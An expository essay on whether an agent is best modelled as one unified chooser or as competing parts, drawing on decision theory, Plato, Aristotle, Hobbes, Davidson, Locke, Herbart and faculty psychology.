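# Modelling an agent as one whole or as competing parts

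## The question and the concepts it needs

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is something that acts to achieve goals, usually a person but sometimes an animal, a firm or a computer program. A unitary model describes the agent by one set of beliefs and one ranking of outcomes, and derives its behaviour from both. A composite model describes it by several parts with different aims and a rule for how those parts produce behaviour. The choice between them is at least as old as Plato, who divided the soul into intellect, the nobler passions and appetite. Economists, biologists and programmers still face it when they try to describe a system's goals.

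### The late riser

At eleven at night, a man resolves to get up at six and go for a run. When the alarm rings, he turns it off and sleeps until nine.

On the unitary description, there is one man whose valuation changed overnight. At eleven he ranked the run above the extra sleep, so he set the alarm, but by six he had reversed that ranking, so he turned it off. Both times he did what he ranked highest, and only the change needs explaining. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, offers one explanation: the man in bed is not fully alert and cannot picture what being late will be like, so he is "not a different he, just an incomplete one". The philosopher Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, describes another: temptation can corrupt a person's judgement, so that he does what he judges best at the time, though he would have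 judged otherwise in a calmer moment.

The composite description divides the person into two parts, one that cares about health and the next day's work and another that cares about warmth and sleep. The first sets the alarm and the second turns it off. The description also needs an arbitrator, a rule or component that selects one action when the parts favour different ones. Here the rule is that the parts take turns. Schelling speaks of people behaving as if "two selves were alternately in command". The precautions people take make this way of talking attractive. A man who puts the alarm clock on the far side of the room treats his morning self much as he would treat another person he did not trust.

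A case of this kind requires more than a change of mind between evening and morning. People do not want dinner just after breakfast, and nobody thinks that their breakfast and dinner selves are in conflict. Schelling illustrates the difference with a hotel room example. Someone who expects to want the late film normally asks for a room with a television. The person he has in mind expects to want the film and *for that reason* asks for a room without a television, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Likewise, at eleven the late riser has a preference about what he does at six, expects to have the opposite preference at six, and would settle the matter in advance if he could.

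In another version of the story, the man lies in bed thinking the whole time that he ought to get up. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what is best. His behaviour is the same as in the earlier version, but his judgement has not changed overnight, so anyone who gives the unitary description has to decide whether his "valuation" refers to what he judges best or to what he does.

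### Three claims about the same man

Someone who calls the late riser "two people" may be making any of three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The first, about mechanism, is that the man really consists of parts with different aims. Psychologists and neuroscientists would have to look inside him to find out. The second, about description, is that a forecaster predicts his behaviour best by treating him as if he had such parts, whatever he consists of. A long enough record of his mornings could settle that. The third, a norm, is that the man ought to act as one whole. People usually raise it in reply to the other two. No record of his mornings bears on it directly, because it is a claim about what he has reason to do.

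Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. For mechanism, suppose three friends spend their Sundays together and want different things, but two of them always give way to the third. The trio is literally made of parts with aims. Yet an observer who knows the third friend's ranking can predict every Sunday, and learns nothing useful from the other two. There is also no reason the friends ought to act as one, since they could go their separate ways.

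A slime mould shows how the descriptive claim can stand alone. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell. In a maze with food in it, it sends tubes down every path, then withdraws from the useless ones until the shortest route remains. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, compares how different sciences model this. Control theorists write one equation for the density of protoplasm in each stretch of tube, which drifts towards a set point and towards the density next door; there are no aims in it beyond the set points. Developmental biologists treat regions of the cell as "competent sub-agents" with local goals. In symbols, the goal of the whole is

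G = f(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, C)

where each g is the goal of one region and C is the mechanism that coordinates them. That is a composite model in one line, although it leaves f open, and until somebody fills it in the formula predicts nothing. Hallgren treats the attribution of agency as a kind of compression, to be judged by how well it predicts, and holds that the sub-agent model does better on how the organism copes with new disturbances while the feedback model does well in stable surroundings. Suppose that is right. It still would not follow that a patch of protoplasm wants anything, and a slime mould is under no obligation to be of one mind.

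The norm can also stand alone. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1989) argues that a person has to regard herself as one agent for practical reasons, whatever the metaphysical facts about her are. One reason is that she has only one body to act with. Korsgaard imagines the two halves of a brain disagreeing and each sending its own orders to the limbs. Neither half gets anything done until they agree. Her other reason is that a person who is making up her mind thinks of herself as something over and above her desires that chooses between them. Even if the strongest desire always wins, she does not wait to see which one that is. Neither reason depends on her having parts with aims. The norm applies to a woman who never wavers, and whose every move a single ranking predicts, just as much as to the late riser, though she finds it easy to obey.

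The norm does not determine whose aim should win. Most people side with the man who set the alarm. Schelling does too, but he points out that he writes only when awake, "and the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented".

### Preference and utility

Decision theory gives the unitary model an exact form, based on the notion of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as considering A more desirable or more worthy of choice. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains what a person chooses, while many economists take it to be only the choice itself or the disposition to make it. The akratic man in bed prefers to get up in the philosophers' sense, but prefers to stay in bed in the economists' sense.

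Suppose that at eleven at night he is considering three options: run at six, walk at seven, or sleep until nine. His preferences are *complete* if, for every pair, he finds at least one option at least as good as the other. They are *transitive* if, whenever he finds the run at least as good as the walk and the walk at least as good as the sleep, he also finds the run at least as good as the sleep. Suppose he prefers the run to the walk and the walk to the sleep. We can then score each option by counting how many of the three it is at least as good as, including itself. The run gets 3, the walk 2 and the sleep 1. These scores are a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

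The counting works for any finite list, ties included, as long as both conditions hold. Without transitivity, he might prefer the run to the walk, the walk to the sleep and the sleep to the run, and then the run's number would have to be higher than itself. Without completeness, there might be two options he does not rank against each other. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so giving those options numbers would imply a tie or a preference that he does not have.

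So far the numbers represent only an order, so 3, 2.5 and 1 would have done just as well. This becomes a problem once there is risk. Suppose the man owns an old clock and a reliable phone. If he sets the clock for six, there is a 60 per cent chance that it rings and he runs, and a 40 per cent chance that it fails and he sleeps until nine. If he sets the phone for seven, he walks for certain. The clock averages 2.2 with either set of numbers, which is more than the walk's original 2 but less than 2.5, so the order alone does not determine which he should set.

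Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by using the gambles themselves as the measuring rod. Ask the man how reliable the clock would have to be for him to find it exactly as good as the phone. If he answers three quarters, then the walk lies three quarters of the way up a scale that has the sleep at 0 and the run at 1. The value of any gamble is then its *expected utility*, the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up:

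EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

where L is the gamble (decision theorists say "lottery"), each O is an outcome and each p its probability. The 60 per cent clock scores 0.6, less than the walk's 0.75, so he sets the phone. A 90 per cent clock would score 0.9, and he would set that instead. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Put the sleep at 1 and the run at 5, and the walk must be at 4. For the same reason the numbers of two different people cannot be compared without further assumptions, and the point carries over to two parts of one person.

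All this takes for granted that the man weighs gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences make that a correct description, and they needed four axioms. Completeness and transitivity, applied now to lotteries, are the first two. (The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than at the start.)

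The third, continuity, requires that when one option ranks between two others, some gamble between the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. For the late riser, there must be some reliability at which the clock and the phone are equally good. The axiom rules out any outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it is never worth taking. Death is often said to be such an outcome, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the people who say this would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

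The fourth is independence. If the man likes one lottery at least as much as another, mixing the same third possibility into both, at the same probability, must not reverse his ranking. Suppose he prefers the 90 per cent clock to the phone, then learns of a one in ten chance that builders next door will wake him at five whichever he sets. He should still prefer the clock.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, according to some utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. This describes the agent's preferences without specifying how the agent forms them, so the agent need not calculate expected utilities. Philosophers who regard the axioms as requirements of rationality are adding a normative claim, which needs a separate argument.

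In these lotteries the probabilities are given. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that a longer list of axioms, applied to choices whose results depend on uncertain events, yields both a utility function and a single probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. The unitary model consists of these two functions.

### Ties and gaps

Completeness allows ties, which are easy to confuse with missing preferences. Suppose the man has no preference between the run and an early breakfast with his brother. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, a paper on artificial agents that would let people turn them off, tests which it is by slightly improving one option, say by adding good coffee after the run. If the man is *indifferent*, the two options were exactly level and any improvement to one would make him prefer it, so he now prefers the run with coffee to the breakfast. If he still has no preference,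 he had a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one option.

No utility function can represent a gap. The run with coffee must get a higher number than the run without. He ranks the breakfast neither above nor below either run, so it would need the same number as both, which is impossible because their numbers differ.

An observer cannot tell from a single choice which of the two it is, because the man has to do something at six and will pick one option in either case. Completeness is therefore automatic on the economists' reading of preference. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) separates the two readings by giving each agent two rankings. The first contains only the comparisons the agent is sure of, and is transitive but may have gaps. The second contains what the agent picks from each pair, and is complete but may contain cycles. The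 agent may be a single person, a family or a board of directors.

### Names for the parts

Writers who model an agent as parts use several words for those parts, and only some of these words imply that a part has its own aim.

A *faculty* is a power of a mind, such as reason, memory or appetite, named for the kind of operation it performs. Writers have never agreed on which faculties there are. Some scholastic philosophers counted five groups, while John Calvin counted only intellect and will. Saying that the late riser has a memory means that he can remember things, and does not imply that anything inside him is trying to remember them.

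A *drive* is a recurring push towards one kind of result, such as food or sleep, and it typically grows stronger the longer the person goes without. A drive has a direction in much the same sense that a thermostat does, and it need not have beliefs or plans.

*Desire* involves an aim, but the aim belongs to the person. When the man desires sleep, the desire is a state he is in and does not itself want anything. Much of the slide from unitary to composite talk comes from phrases like "his desire for sleep got its way", which treat the desire as if it had an aim of its own.

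*Will* is the power to settle on a course and keep to it. Holton distinguishes it from desire using the idea of a resolution, an intention meant to withstand contrary inclinations that the person expects to have. He argues that keeping a resolution draws on will-power, a distinct faculty that, roughly like a muscle, takes effort to use, tires in the short run and grows stronger with exercise. Will-power in this sense has no aims of its own and would support any resolution equally well.

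A *subagent* is a part that is itself described as having aims, and often beliefs and strategies too. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on artificial agents, treats a system with incomplete preferences as a market of subagents. It relays the argument that these subagents would make contracts with one another until the gaps in the market's preferences had closed. A part without aims, such as a muscle, could not make a contract. If the late riser's two parts are subagents in this sense, the evening one could offer the morning one an extra hour in bed on Sunday in exchange for getting up today.

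## The argument from inner conflict

A bargain between the late riser's two parts is possible only if he has two parts. The classic argument that a person must have parts comes from Plato, in Book IV of the *Republic*. Socrates and Glaucon have found justice in a city whose money-makers, soldiers and rulers each do their own work. To find it in one man in the same way, they need him to have three parts as well. So Socrates asks whether we learn with one part of ourselves, get angry with another and desire food and sex with a third, or whether the whole soul is at work each time. He warns Glaucon that their present method will never settle this properly and that there is a longer, harder one, but he continues with the shorter method.

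### The thirsty man who refuses

The argument runs as follows.

1. Nothing can do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing, at the same time.
2. Assent and dissent are opposites, and so are reaching for a thing and pushing it away. Desire belongs with assent and reaching, refusal with dissent and pushing away.
3. Thirst, taken by itself, is a desire for drink, whether the drink is good or bad, hot or cold.
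4. People are often thirsty and still refuse to drink.
5. So one thing in the thirsty man's soul draws him to drink, and a different thing holds him back.

Socrates then assigns the holding back to a rational part, because it comes from calculation. He assigns the pull, which comes from "affections and diseases", to an appetitive part that is also responsible for hunger and lust.

Socrates tests the qualifications in the first premise on two puzzles. A man who stands still while waving his hands seems to be at rest and in motion at once. Socrates replies that part of him is at rest and part of him moves. A top spinning on a fixed peg is harder, because the whole top seems both to stand still and to turn. Socrates answers that the top is at rest with respect to its axis, since it leans to neither side, and in motion with respect to its circumference. If it begins to wobble, it is not at rest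 in any respect.

Plato later gives the example of an archer. People said that an archer's hands push the bow away and pull it closer at the same time, but Plato has Socrates correct them by saying that one hand pushes and the other pulls.

Socrates's examples of the archer and the top support different conclusions about the thirsty man who refuses to drink. An archer's hands are separable parts of him, but a top's axis is not a part that could be removed. If the soul is like the archer, one part of it desires the drink and another refuses it. Socrates treats the soul this way without saying why. If the soul is instead like the top, a single thing desires and refuses in different respects, and a defender of the unitary model can accept the whole argument. Paul Shorey, in the notes to his 1930 translation, glosses the Greek for "in the same respect" as "in the same part or aspect of itself",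 which covers both cases.

The argument needs the third premise. University of Vermont course notes on Plato's psychology compare the *Republic* with the earlier *Protagoras*, where nothing can force a person who knows what is good and bad to act against that knowledge. Someone who holds that view, and thinks that all desire is for the good, can say that a thirsty man stops wanting the water once he learns that the well is foul, so there is no conflict to explain. Socrates blocks this reply by treating thirst as a desire for drink, whether or not the drink is good, so the man can still want the water after he learns that it is foul.

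### Leontius and Odysseus

Glaucon suspects that anger belongs with appetite. Socrates answers with a story about Leontius, who was walking up from the port of Piraeus when he noticed corpses lying at the place of execution. He wanted to look but was also disgusted. For a while he covered his head. Then the desire overpowered him, and he ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open, cursed his eyes and told them to take their fill of the fine sight. Socrates attributes the outburst to *thumos*, usually translated as spirit, the element with which people feel anger and indignation. It opposed Leontius's appetite, so by the principle of opposites the two are distinct.

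Spirit is harder to separate from reason, because Socrates thinks that spirit normally takes reason's side. Glaucon points out that children are full of rage from birth, but most of them develop reason late and some never do. Socrates agrees and adds that animals show spirit too. He also quotes a line of Homer in which Odysseus strikes his chest and scolds his own heart. Socrates takes this to show the part that has reflected on better and worse rebuking the part that is merely angry.

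Odysseus is a case of conflict, but the children show only that anger can exist without calculation, which is a weaker point. Many children can walk before they can swim, but that doesn't show that walking and swimming belong to separate parts of an adult. Leontius is not decisive either. His disgust and his anger could both belong to reason, which had presumably told him to keep walking, and then two parts would be enough to explain his conflict.

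### Wanting not to drink

Suppose D stands for the thirsty man's drinking. He wants D and also wants not-D. This leads to a contradiction only if we add that whoever wants not-D does not want D. It would then follow that he wants D and that it is not the case that he wants D.

That addition is correct if "want" refers to a person's overall ranking, since a man who ranks refusing above drinking does not also rank drinking above refusing. It is wrong if "want" refers to desire in the ordinary sense. The man wants the water because it would relieve his thirst, and wants to avoid it because it would make him ill. Only one person is needed to weigh these two considerations. If the relief counts for 3 in favour of drinking and the illness counts for 5 against, he refuses the water and is still thirsty.

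Plato could reply that he called the two attitudes opposites, like pushing and pulling, not contradictories, and that one hand cannot push and pull the same bow at the same time. But one thing can exert opposite forces on another. Physicists routinely model the force between two atoms as an attraction plus a repulsion, both present at once, and the atoms move according to the sum. Physicists would say, as Socrates said of the top, that the atom attracts in one respect and repels in another.

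The two attitudes may also not concern the same thing. Thirst is for drink as such, but the man is not refusing drink as such, since he would gladly drink from a clean well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul*, by the Plato scholar Hendrik Lorenz, avoids this difficulty by making an action the object of both attitudes, so that the man desires to do something and is averse to doing that same thing. That seems right when he has a single cup in front of him. But he could still desire the action in one respect and refuse it in another, so the choice between the archer and the top remains open.

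### How many parts?

Suppose Plato is right that every such conflict requires two parts. A hungry miser outside a cookshop wants to buy a meal and is averse to spending the money. Plato puts hunger and the love of money together in the appetitive part, but the principle of opposites would separate them. The same goes for any other pair of desires that can clash, so a person with twenty desires, each of which can clash with every other, would have twenty parts. Plato can stop at three only by counting some conflicts and ignoring others, and the principle gives no rule for choosing which to count.

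In his treatise *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), Aristotle makes a related complaint about how his predecessors divided the soul. He writes that the soul in a sense has "an infinity of parts". If different powers mark different parts, there must be one part for nutrition, which even plants have, one for perception, one for imagination and so on. These powers differ from one another far more than desire differs from passion, so anyone who separates desire from passion should separate these powers too.

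Aristotle adds that the threefold division breaks up desire. Wish is a form of desire and occurs in the calculating part, while appetite and passion occur in the irrational part, so if the soul has three parts, there will be desire in all of them. Plato would agree, since his rational part loves learning and his spirited part loves honour. The scheme fails if the parts are faculties named after what they do, because three of them then share one operation. But if each part is supposed to have aims, it needs its own desires, and Aristotle has described the scheme correctly without showing a fault in it.

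In Aristotle's own account, a single faculty, appetite in a broad sense that includes wish, sets an animal moving. Thought alone never does, since a doctor can know how to heal without healing anyone. Appetite can have several objects, and these conflict because people have a sense of time. A man may think he should hold back because of what will happen later, while the pleasure in front of him looks good without qualification because he fails to look further ahead.

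In *Orexis as Rationality in Aristotle*, a student prize essay, Kimberly Patterson (1999) considers a man tempted by cake. One line of reasoning tells him that he should avoid unhealthy things and that this cake is unhealthy. Another tells him that sweet things are pleasant and that this cake is sweet. If he eats it, he has followed the short-sighted argument, so the conflict is between two pieces of reasoning in one mind. That makes weakness look very much like a mistake, but Aristotle does not always describe it that way. He also writes that appetite sometimes overpowers wish and sets it in motion, as one sphere moves another.

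### One appetite after another

Premise 1 rules out opposites only when they occur at the same time. Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, describes deliberation as an "alternate succession of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears", which lasts until the person acts or gives the action up as impossible. The thirsty man wants the water, then fears it, then wants it again, then fears it and puts down the cup. He never holds opposite attitudes at the same time, so the principle of opposites does not apply to him, and one thing can have all these attitudes in turn.

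Hobbes defines the will as the last appetite or aversion before an act. He means the act of willing, not a faculty, and John Locke later used this distinction to argue against talk of faculties in general. In Hobbes's account, nothing separate from the appetites and aversions chooses among them. He accepts that animals deliberate too, since they have the same succession of appetites and fears.

The Stoics had already used alternation against Plato. They held that an adult's mind has no parts and is rational throughout. According to Plutarch, they explained the apparent war between passion and reason as one reason turning both ways, too fast for anyone to notice. Lorenz calls the idea ingenious and thinks it must have had some effect in debate. It is hard to test, however, because a Stoic can answer any report of simultaneous conflict by saying that the changes were too quick to notice. Leontius,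 for example, would have reported wanting to look and being disgusted at the same moment.

Hobbes's version is most informative about people who visibly waver, like a swimmer who goes up to cold water several times and backs away. It is less useful for understanding a late riser who lies in bed thinking the whole time that he ought to get up. On Hobbes's definition, his will was to stay in bed, because he acted on that appetite. His judgement that he ought to get up must then be either another appetite, which came too early to count as his will, or something that does not move him at all. Calling an appetite the last one also does not explain why it came last, which a forecaster would want to know.

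### What kind of part?

Readers of Plato disagree about how much each part of the soul resembles an agent. Christopher Bobonich treats the parts in the *Republic* as agent-like. In Lorenz's reconstruction, the argument shows that the soul contains "at least two distinct subjects", one that desires to drink and one that is averse to it. He thinks the non-rational parts can have beliefs, such as that a drink is delightful. He also thinks appetite forms its desires directly from the thought that something would be pleasant. According to the Vermont notes, he considers the arguments good and thinks reasonable Greeks should have accepted them.

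Shorey took the parts much more lightly. He thought that we must treat the mind's faculties as distinct for some purposes and return to the unity of the soul for others, and that the whole question was one of "rhetoric, poetry, and point of view". He believed Plato knew this and stressed whichever side suited the dialogue. The verse about Odysseus supports him to some extent. Plato uses it in the *Republic* to show one part of the soul opposing another, but uses the same passage in the *Phaedo* to show the soul opposing the body. The conflict is the same both times, so we cannot tell from the conflict alone where the division lies.

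The wording of Book IV of the *Republic* gives support both to those who treat the agent as one whole and to those who divide it into parts. Socrates speaks of factions and alliances in the soul, and of a rational part that ought to rule because it looks after the whole. He also speaks of the part *with which* a person reasons, as if it were an instrument and the person did the reasoning. He compares spirit's obedience to reason with a dog's obedience to a shepherd, which doesn't require the dog to understand the shepherd's reasons.

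Even if every premise is true, Plato's example of the thirsty man shows only that there are two bearers of opposite impulses. An impulse towards water requires no beliefs or plans, so something like a drive could have it. Plato's richer conception of the parts owes more to his comparison of the soul with a city, whose parts are people. Korsgaard builds on that comparison and reads the soul as having a constitution. Lorenz credits the *Republic* with restoring the unity of the mind, because it assigns hunger to the soul, whereas the *Phaedo* had assigned it to the body. That unity is harder to maintain the more seriously one takes the idea that the parts are separate subjects. If appetite is what wants the drink, the soul wants it only in the sense in which a family wants a dog when one of the children does.

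### Davidson's narrower argument

The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), thinks that akrasia requires a partition within the agent but ordinary conflict does not. People often have good reasons both for and against an action, and they usually decide without trouble. His definition of akrasia, quoted in *On Two Solutions to Akrasia*, has three conditions: the agent acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered.

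He adapts a case from Freud. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he realises that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. Now suppose the man judged the risk too small to justify the time and trouble, but went back anyway.

The man went back intentionally, so he had a reason, which was to remove a danger. But he had judged that the trouble of going back outweighed this reason. He also accepts the principle that one should act on one's judgement of what is best, all things considered. If he did not, Davidson says, we could explain his action simply by the strength of his wish, and he would not be at odds with himself. His wish to move the branch also caused him to ignore that principle, but it was not a reason to ignore it. Wanting to move a branch does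 nothing to show that people should not act on their best judgement.

Davidson finds the same pattern in wishful thinking, where wanting something to be true makes a person believe it. It is hard to explain how a wish can do this. If we describe the wish as either a blind force, like a gust of wind, or a good reason for the belief, then the person was not irrational.

One person's wish can cause another person's desire without being a reason for it. For example, someone who wants a neighbour to visit his garden might grow a beautiful flower there, which makes the neighbour crave a look at it and come over. Davidson infers that a mind capable of irrationality must also contain partly independent structures, so that a thought in one can cause a thought in another without justifying it.

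These structures differ from Plato's parts. To judge what is best, all things considered, the man must weigh his competing desires together, so temptation and its rivals lie on the same side of the division. Each structure has its own supporting beliefs and desires and is more consistent than the whole person. The structures can overlap, so one belief may belong to several. Davidson denies that any of them must contain a little agent, and he leaves open how many there are and whether they are permanent. He also describes nothing that arbitrates between them. His account allows for the man's return to the park, but it does not predict whether he will go back next time.

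Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* reports and tries to answer two objections from John Heil's *Divided Minds*. The first is that the picture of a divided mind becomes implausible once someone spells out the metaphor. The second, which bears directly on Davidson's claim that the partition is necessary, is that other models explain irrationality without dividing the mind. For example, a desire's power to move a person may exceed the weight he gives it in his judgement. Davidson can answer that this only restates what needed explaining. His critic can say the same about the partition, because Davidson draws its boundaries where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

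Ota (2005), in *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか*, a Japanese article on how to explain irrational beliefs, argues that dividing the mind into parts is inconsistent with Davidson's own holism. Davidson holds that a belief is the belief it is partly because of its connections with a person's other beliefs. Ota argues that motivated irrationality offers a simpler explanation. Davidson saw the tension and answered that it is a matter of degree, since we can make sense of small inconsistencies in a largely coherent person but become less able to tell what he thinks as they grow.

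Davidson also admits that a mental cause can fail to be a reason for its effect without making the person irrational. A man may recall a name by humming a tune, though the tune is no reason to think the name is right. If the mind is divided wherever a cause is not a reason, then humming divides him, and the number of parts begins to grow again. Davidson's other exception is self-improvement. When the late riser trains himself to enjoy early mornings because he wants to be healthier, his wish for health causes a new liking without being a reason for it, so by the same test he is divided too.

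## The objection that faculties are artificial divisions

If humming a tune to recall a name is enough to divide a man in two, the division may come more from the person who draws it than from the man. Philosophers raised this suspicion about the faculties long before Davidson. They objected that only the man thinks and wants, and that "reason" and "appetite" are names for things he does, which careless speakers treat as things inside him.

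### Who does the weaving?

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle argues that saying the soul is angry, afraid or thinking is as inexact as saying that it weaves webs or builds houses. It is better to say that the man does these things with his soul. Aristotle is talking about the whole soul, but anyone who agrees with him is unlikely to exempt one of its three parts. If the soul does not get thirsty, neither does its appetitive part. Aristotle does treat the mind as a special case, perhaps an independent substance that cannot perish, but he still ascribes thinking, loving and hating to the person who has it.

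Carter, in *Does the Soul Weave?*, disputes the usual reading of this passage. Aristotle is asking in this chapter whether the soul moves, and has argued that it does so only incidentally, as sailors move when their ship does. But anger seems to be a kind of motion, so if the soul gets angry, it seems to move. Carter takes the remark about weaving to block that inference. The soul can cause the motion of anger in the body, just as a weaver causes motion in the threads. On this reading the soul really does get angry and weave. Carter points out that Aristotle often makes the soul the subject of verbs such as "knows". He thinks Aristotle prefers "the man does it with his soul" partly because nobody will infer from that wording that the soul moves.

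If Carter is right, the passage expresses a preference about wording and does not forbid saying that the soul acts. Either way, the preferred wording does little to undermine the idea that an agent has parts, since a man weaves with his hands, and his hands are real parts of him.

### The singing faculty

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume I*, Locke describes the will as the mind's power to begin or hold back an action by preferring to do so, and the understanding as its power to perceive. He accepts calling these powers faculties. But he objects that when people say the will commands the lower faculties, or that it follows the understanding, they imagine "so many distinct agents in us", each with its own province and authority, giving orders and obeying them.

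He argues that this picture has no natural stopping point. Choosing and conceiving are kinds of thinking, just as walking and dancing are kinds of motion. If choosing requires a will that chooses, then dancing requires a dancing faculty that dances, and we may as well say that "the singing faculty sings". He also argues that such explanations are empty. When physicians said that the digestive faculty digested meat and the expulsive faculty drove things out of the body, they were saying only that something able to digest did the digesting and something able to expel did the expelling.

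His remaining argument is that powers belong to agents, and one power cannot have another. Since the will and freedom are both powers, asking whether the will is free is like asking whether sleep is swift or virtue square. One power cannot act on another either. When a man's singing sets him dancing, the act of singing leads to the act of dancing, and he does both. His *ability* to sing does nothing to his *ability* to dance. This matters for any composite model whose parts are faculties, because those parts have to push, persuade or overrule one another.

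Locke still has to explain weakness of will without a rebellious faculty, and his example is a drunkard. The man sees his health and money going, admits that they are worth far more than a glass of wine, and resolves between bouts to stop. But at the usual hour he feels uneasy without his drink and his companions, and he goes to the tavern. Locke argues that an absent good moves nobody until its absence makes him uneasy, and that the most pressing uneasiness a man thinks he can remove ordinarily determines what he does. The drunkard could also suspend his desire while he examines it, but he doesn't.

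Locke's account has no inner agents, but it does have many separate uneasinesses that push in different directions, and a rule that the most pressing one wins. This is close to a composite model made of drives, with the rule as arbitrator. So Locke's objection counts against inner agents, but he relies on a different kind of division himself. And unless someone can tell which uneasiness is the most pressing before the man sets off for the tavern, the rule explains no more than appealing to a digestive faculty does.

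### Herbart's ideas in conflict

The German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart, who took over Kant's chair at Königsberg in 1809, wanted to get rid of faculties altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johann Friedrich Herbart* (2015) sets out four of his arguments. First, "memory" is a general name for particular cases of recall, so it cannot produce them. Second, faculty psychologists don't explain how one faculty causes another to act. Third, their account leaves the self's powers permanently at war with one another. Fourth, and most serious for Herbart, they neglect the exact description of particular cases, which every empirical science needs.

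In his own psychology, the only elements are representations, roughly a person's individual perceptions and ideas. Similar ones merge, while opposed ones inhibit each other. Take two fully opposed representations with strengths a and b, where a is the stronger. Herbart argued that the total amount of inhibition must equal b, and that the two share it in inverse proportion to their strengths:

loss to a = b² / (a + b)

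loss to b = ab / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 2, the stronger loses 0.8 and keeps 2.2, and the weaker loses 1.2 and keeps 0.8. Two representations can never push each other out of consciousness completely, but together they can push out a third. This happens when the strength of the third is no greater than

b √(a / (a + b))

which here is about 1.55. Herbart used the result to explain how a person can have a sincere resolution that does nothing for him when he needs it. Other thoughts are occupying him too strongly. The late riser's resolution might still be somewhere in him at six in the morning, at a strength of 1.5.

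Herbart had complained of a war among the faculties, but in his own theory ideas compete instead. These ideas are smaller and far more numerous than reason and appetite, but they are still parts, and his formula determines the outcome of their conflict. The formula is more definite than anything the faculty psychologists offered, since it gives the exact strength an idea needs to remain conscious. But nobody could check it. Herbart believed that psychologists could borrow calculation from physics but not experiment or measurement, so he had no way to find the values of a and b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his mathematical psychology a dead end, though it encouraged early experimenters such as Gustav Fechner to apply mathematics to the mind.

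### Names for kinds of operation

Defenders of faculties reply that they never meant agents. A faculty name marks a class of operations, and the person performs all of them.

The ideas behind this reply are in Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, written in the thirteenth century. He argues that a power is by nature a power to do something, so we distinguish powers by their acts, and acts by their objects. Sight and hearing are different powers because colour and sound are different objects. But he ascribes the acts to the person. He says, for example, that when a hand strikes someone, it is strictly speaking the man who strikes with his hand.

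Leibniz's *New Essays on Human Understanding* answers Locke in the form of a dialogue. The scholastics had long argued about whether the soul's faculties are distinct from the soul. Leibniz declines to settle this, because even if they were distinct, it would be extravagant to call them agents. In Jonathan Bennett's modernised wording (2005), "Faculties or qualities don't act; rather, substances act through faculties." Leibniz defends the ordinary way of talking about faculties as shorthand. Saying that heat can melt wax means that a hot body can melt it, and asking whether the will is free means asking whether the man is free when he wills.

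Leibniz does disagree with Locke on one point. Locke had compared thinking and choosing with singing and dancing, where one may merely be the occasion for the other. Leibniz answers that choice depends on thought, because we can only will what we think good, and people with a more developed understanding choose better. Dancing doesn't depend on singing, since people can dance without it. If Leibniz is right, "the will follows the understanding" is a true statement about how two kinds of operation are related, and we don't have to treat the will and the understanding as separate agents, one obeying the other. It remains unclear how close the relation is. Locke's drunkard thinks health the greater good and goes to the tavern anyway, so Leibniz has to explain in what sense the wine seems good to the drunkard at the time.

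Later defenders kept the reply and changed the list of faculties. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid divided the powers of the mind into understanding and will, but warned that we use both in nearly everything we do and that the division is mainly a convenience. William Hamilton, another Scot, preferred the three classes of knowledge, feeling and conation, his word for striving. He thought of the mind as a single indivisible energy and of its faculties as special forms of its activity.

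Michael Maher, one of the neo-scholastics who revived Aquinas's philosophy in the nineteenth century, stated the reply most fully. For him, a faculty is the mind's capability for a particular kind of activity. It is not a part of the soul as an arm is a part of the body, and it does not produce mental states by itself. One mind acts in different ways. Maher admits that ascribing an operation to a faculty does not explain it. He compares the psychologist to someone who lists a tendency to cause sleep among the properties of opium to group it with similar drugs. Psychologists also have to sort their facts, and they explain a complex state by tracing it back to simpler operations, so they need a list of the simplest kinds.

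Maher also noticed that the critics disagreed about what was wrong. The English psychologist James Sully complained that faculty theory made the faculties into detached powers with no influence on one another, while German critics complained that it put them in constant conflict. Maher thought it rather unfair to condemn the faculties on both charges. He allowed that philosophers had invited such criticism by talking as if faculties acted on their own, but he attributed that to the limits of language.

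### What the reply gives up

Those who give this reply concede nearly everything Locke wanted. Locke says outright that he does not deny there are faculties in the body and the mind, and he thinks it would be an affectation to stop using the words. But he denies that faculties are agents, as do Aquinas, Leibniz and Maher.

There is still disagreement about whether anyone ever made the mistake of treating faculties as agencies. In *The Faculty Psychology And Associationism*, the psychologist G. F. Stout takes a middle position. He thinks hardly anyone openly held this view, and that most of the older psychologists would have rejected the charge if someone had put it to them clearly. But they often wrote as though a faculty caused the processes they filed under it, and once they had named the faculty, they tended to stop looking for a cause.

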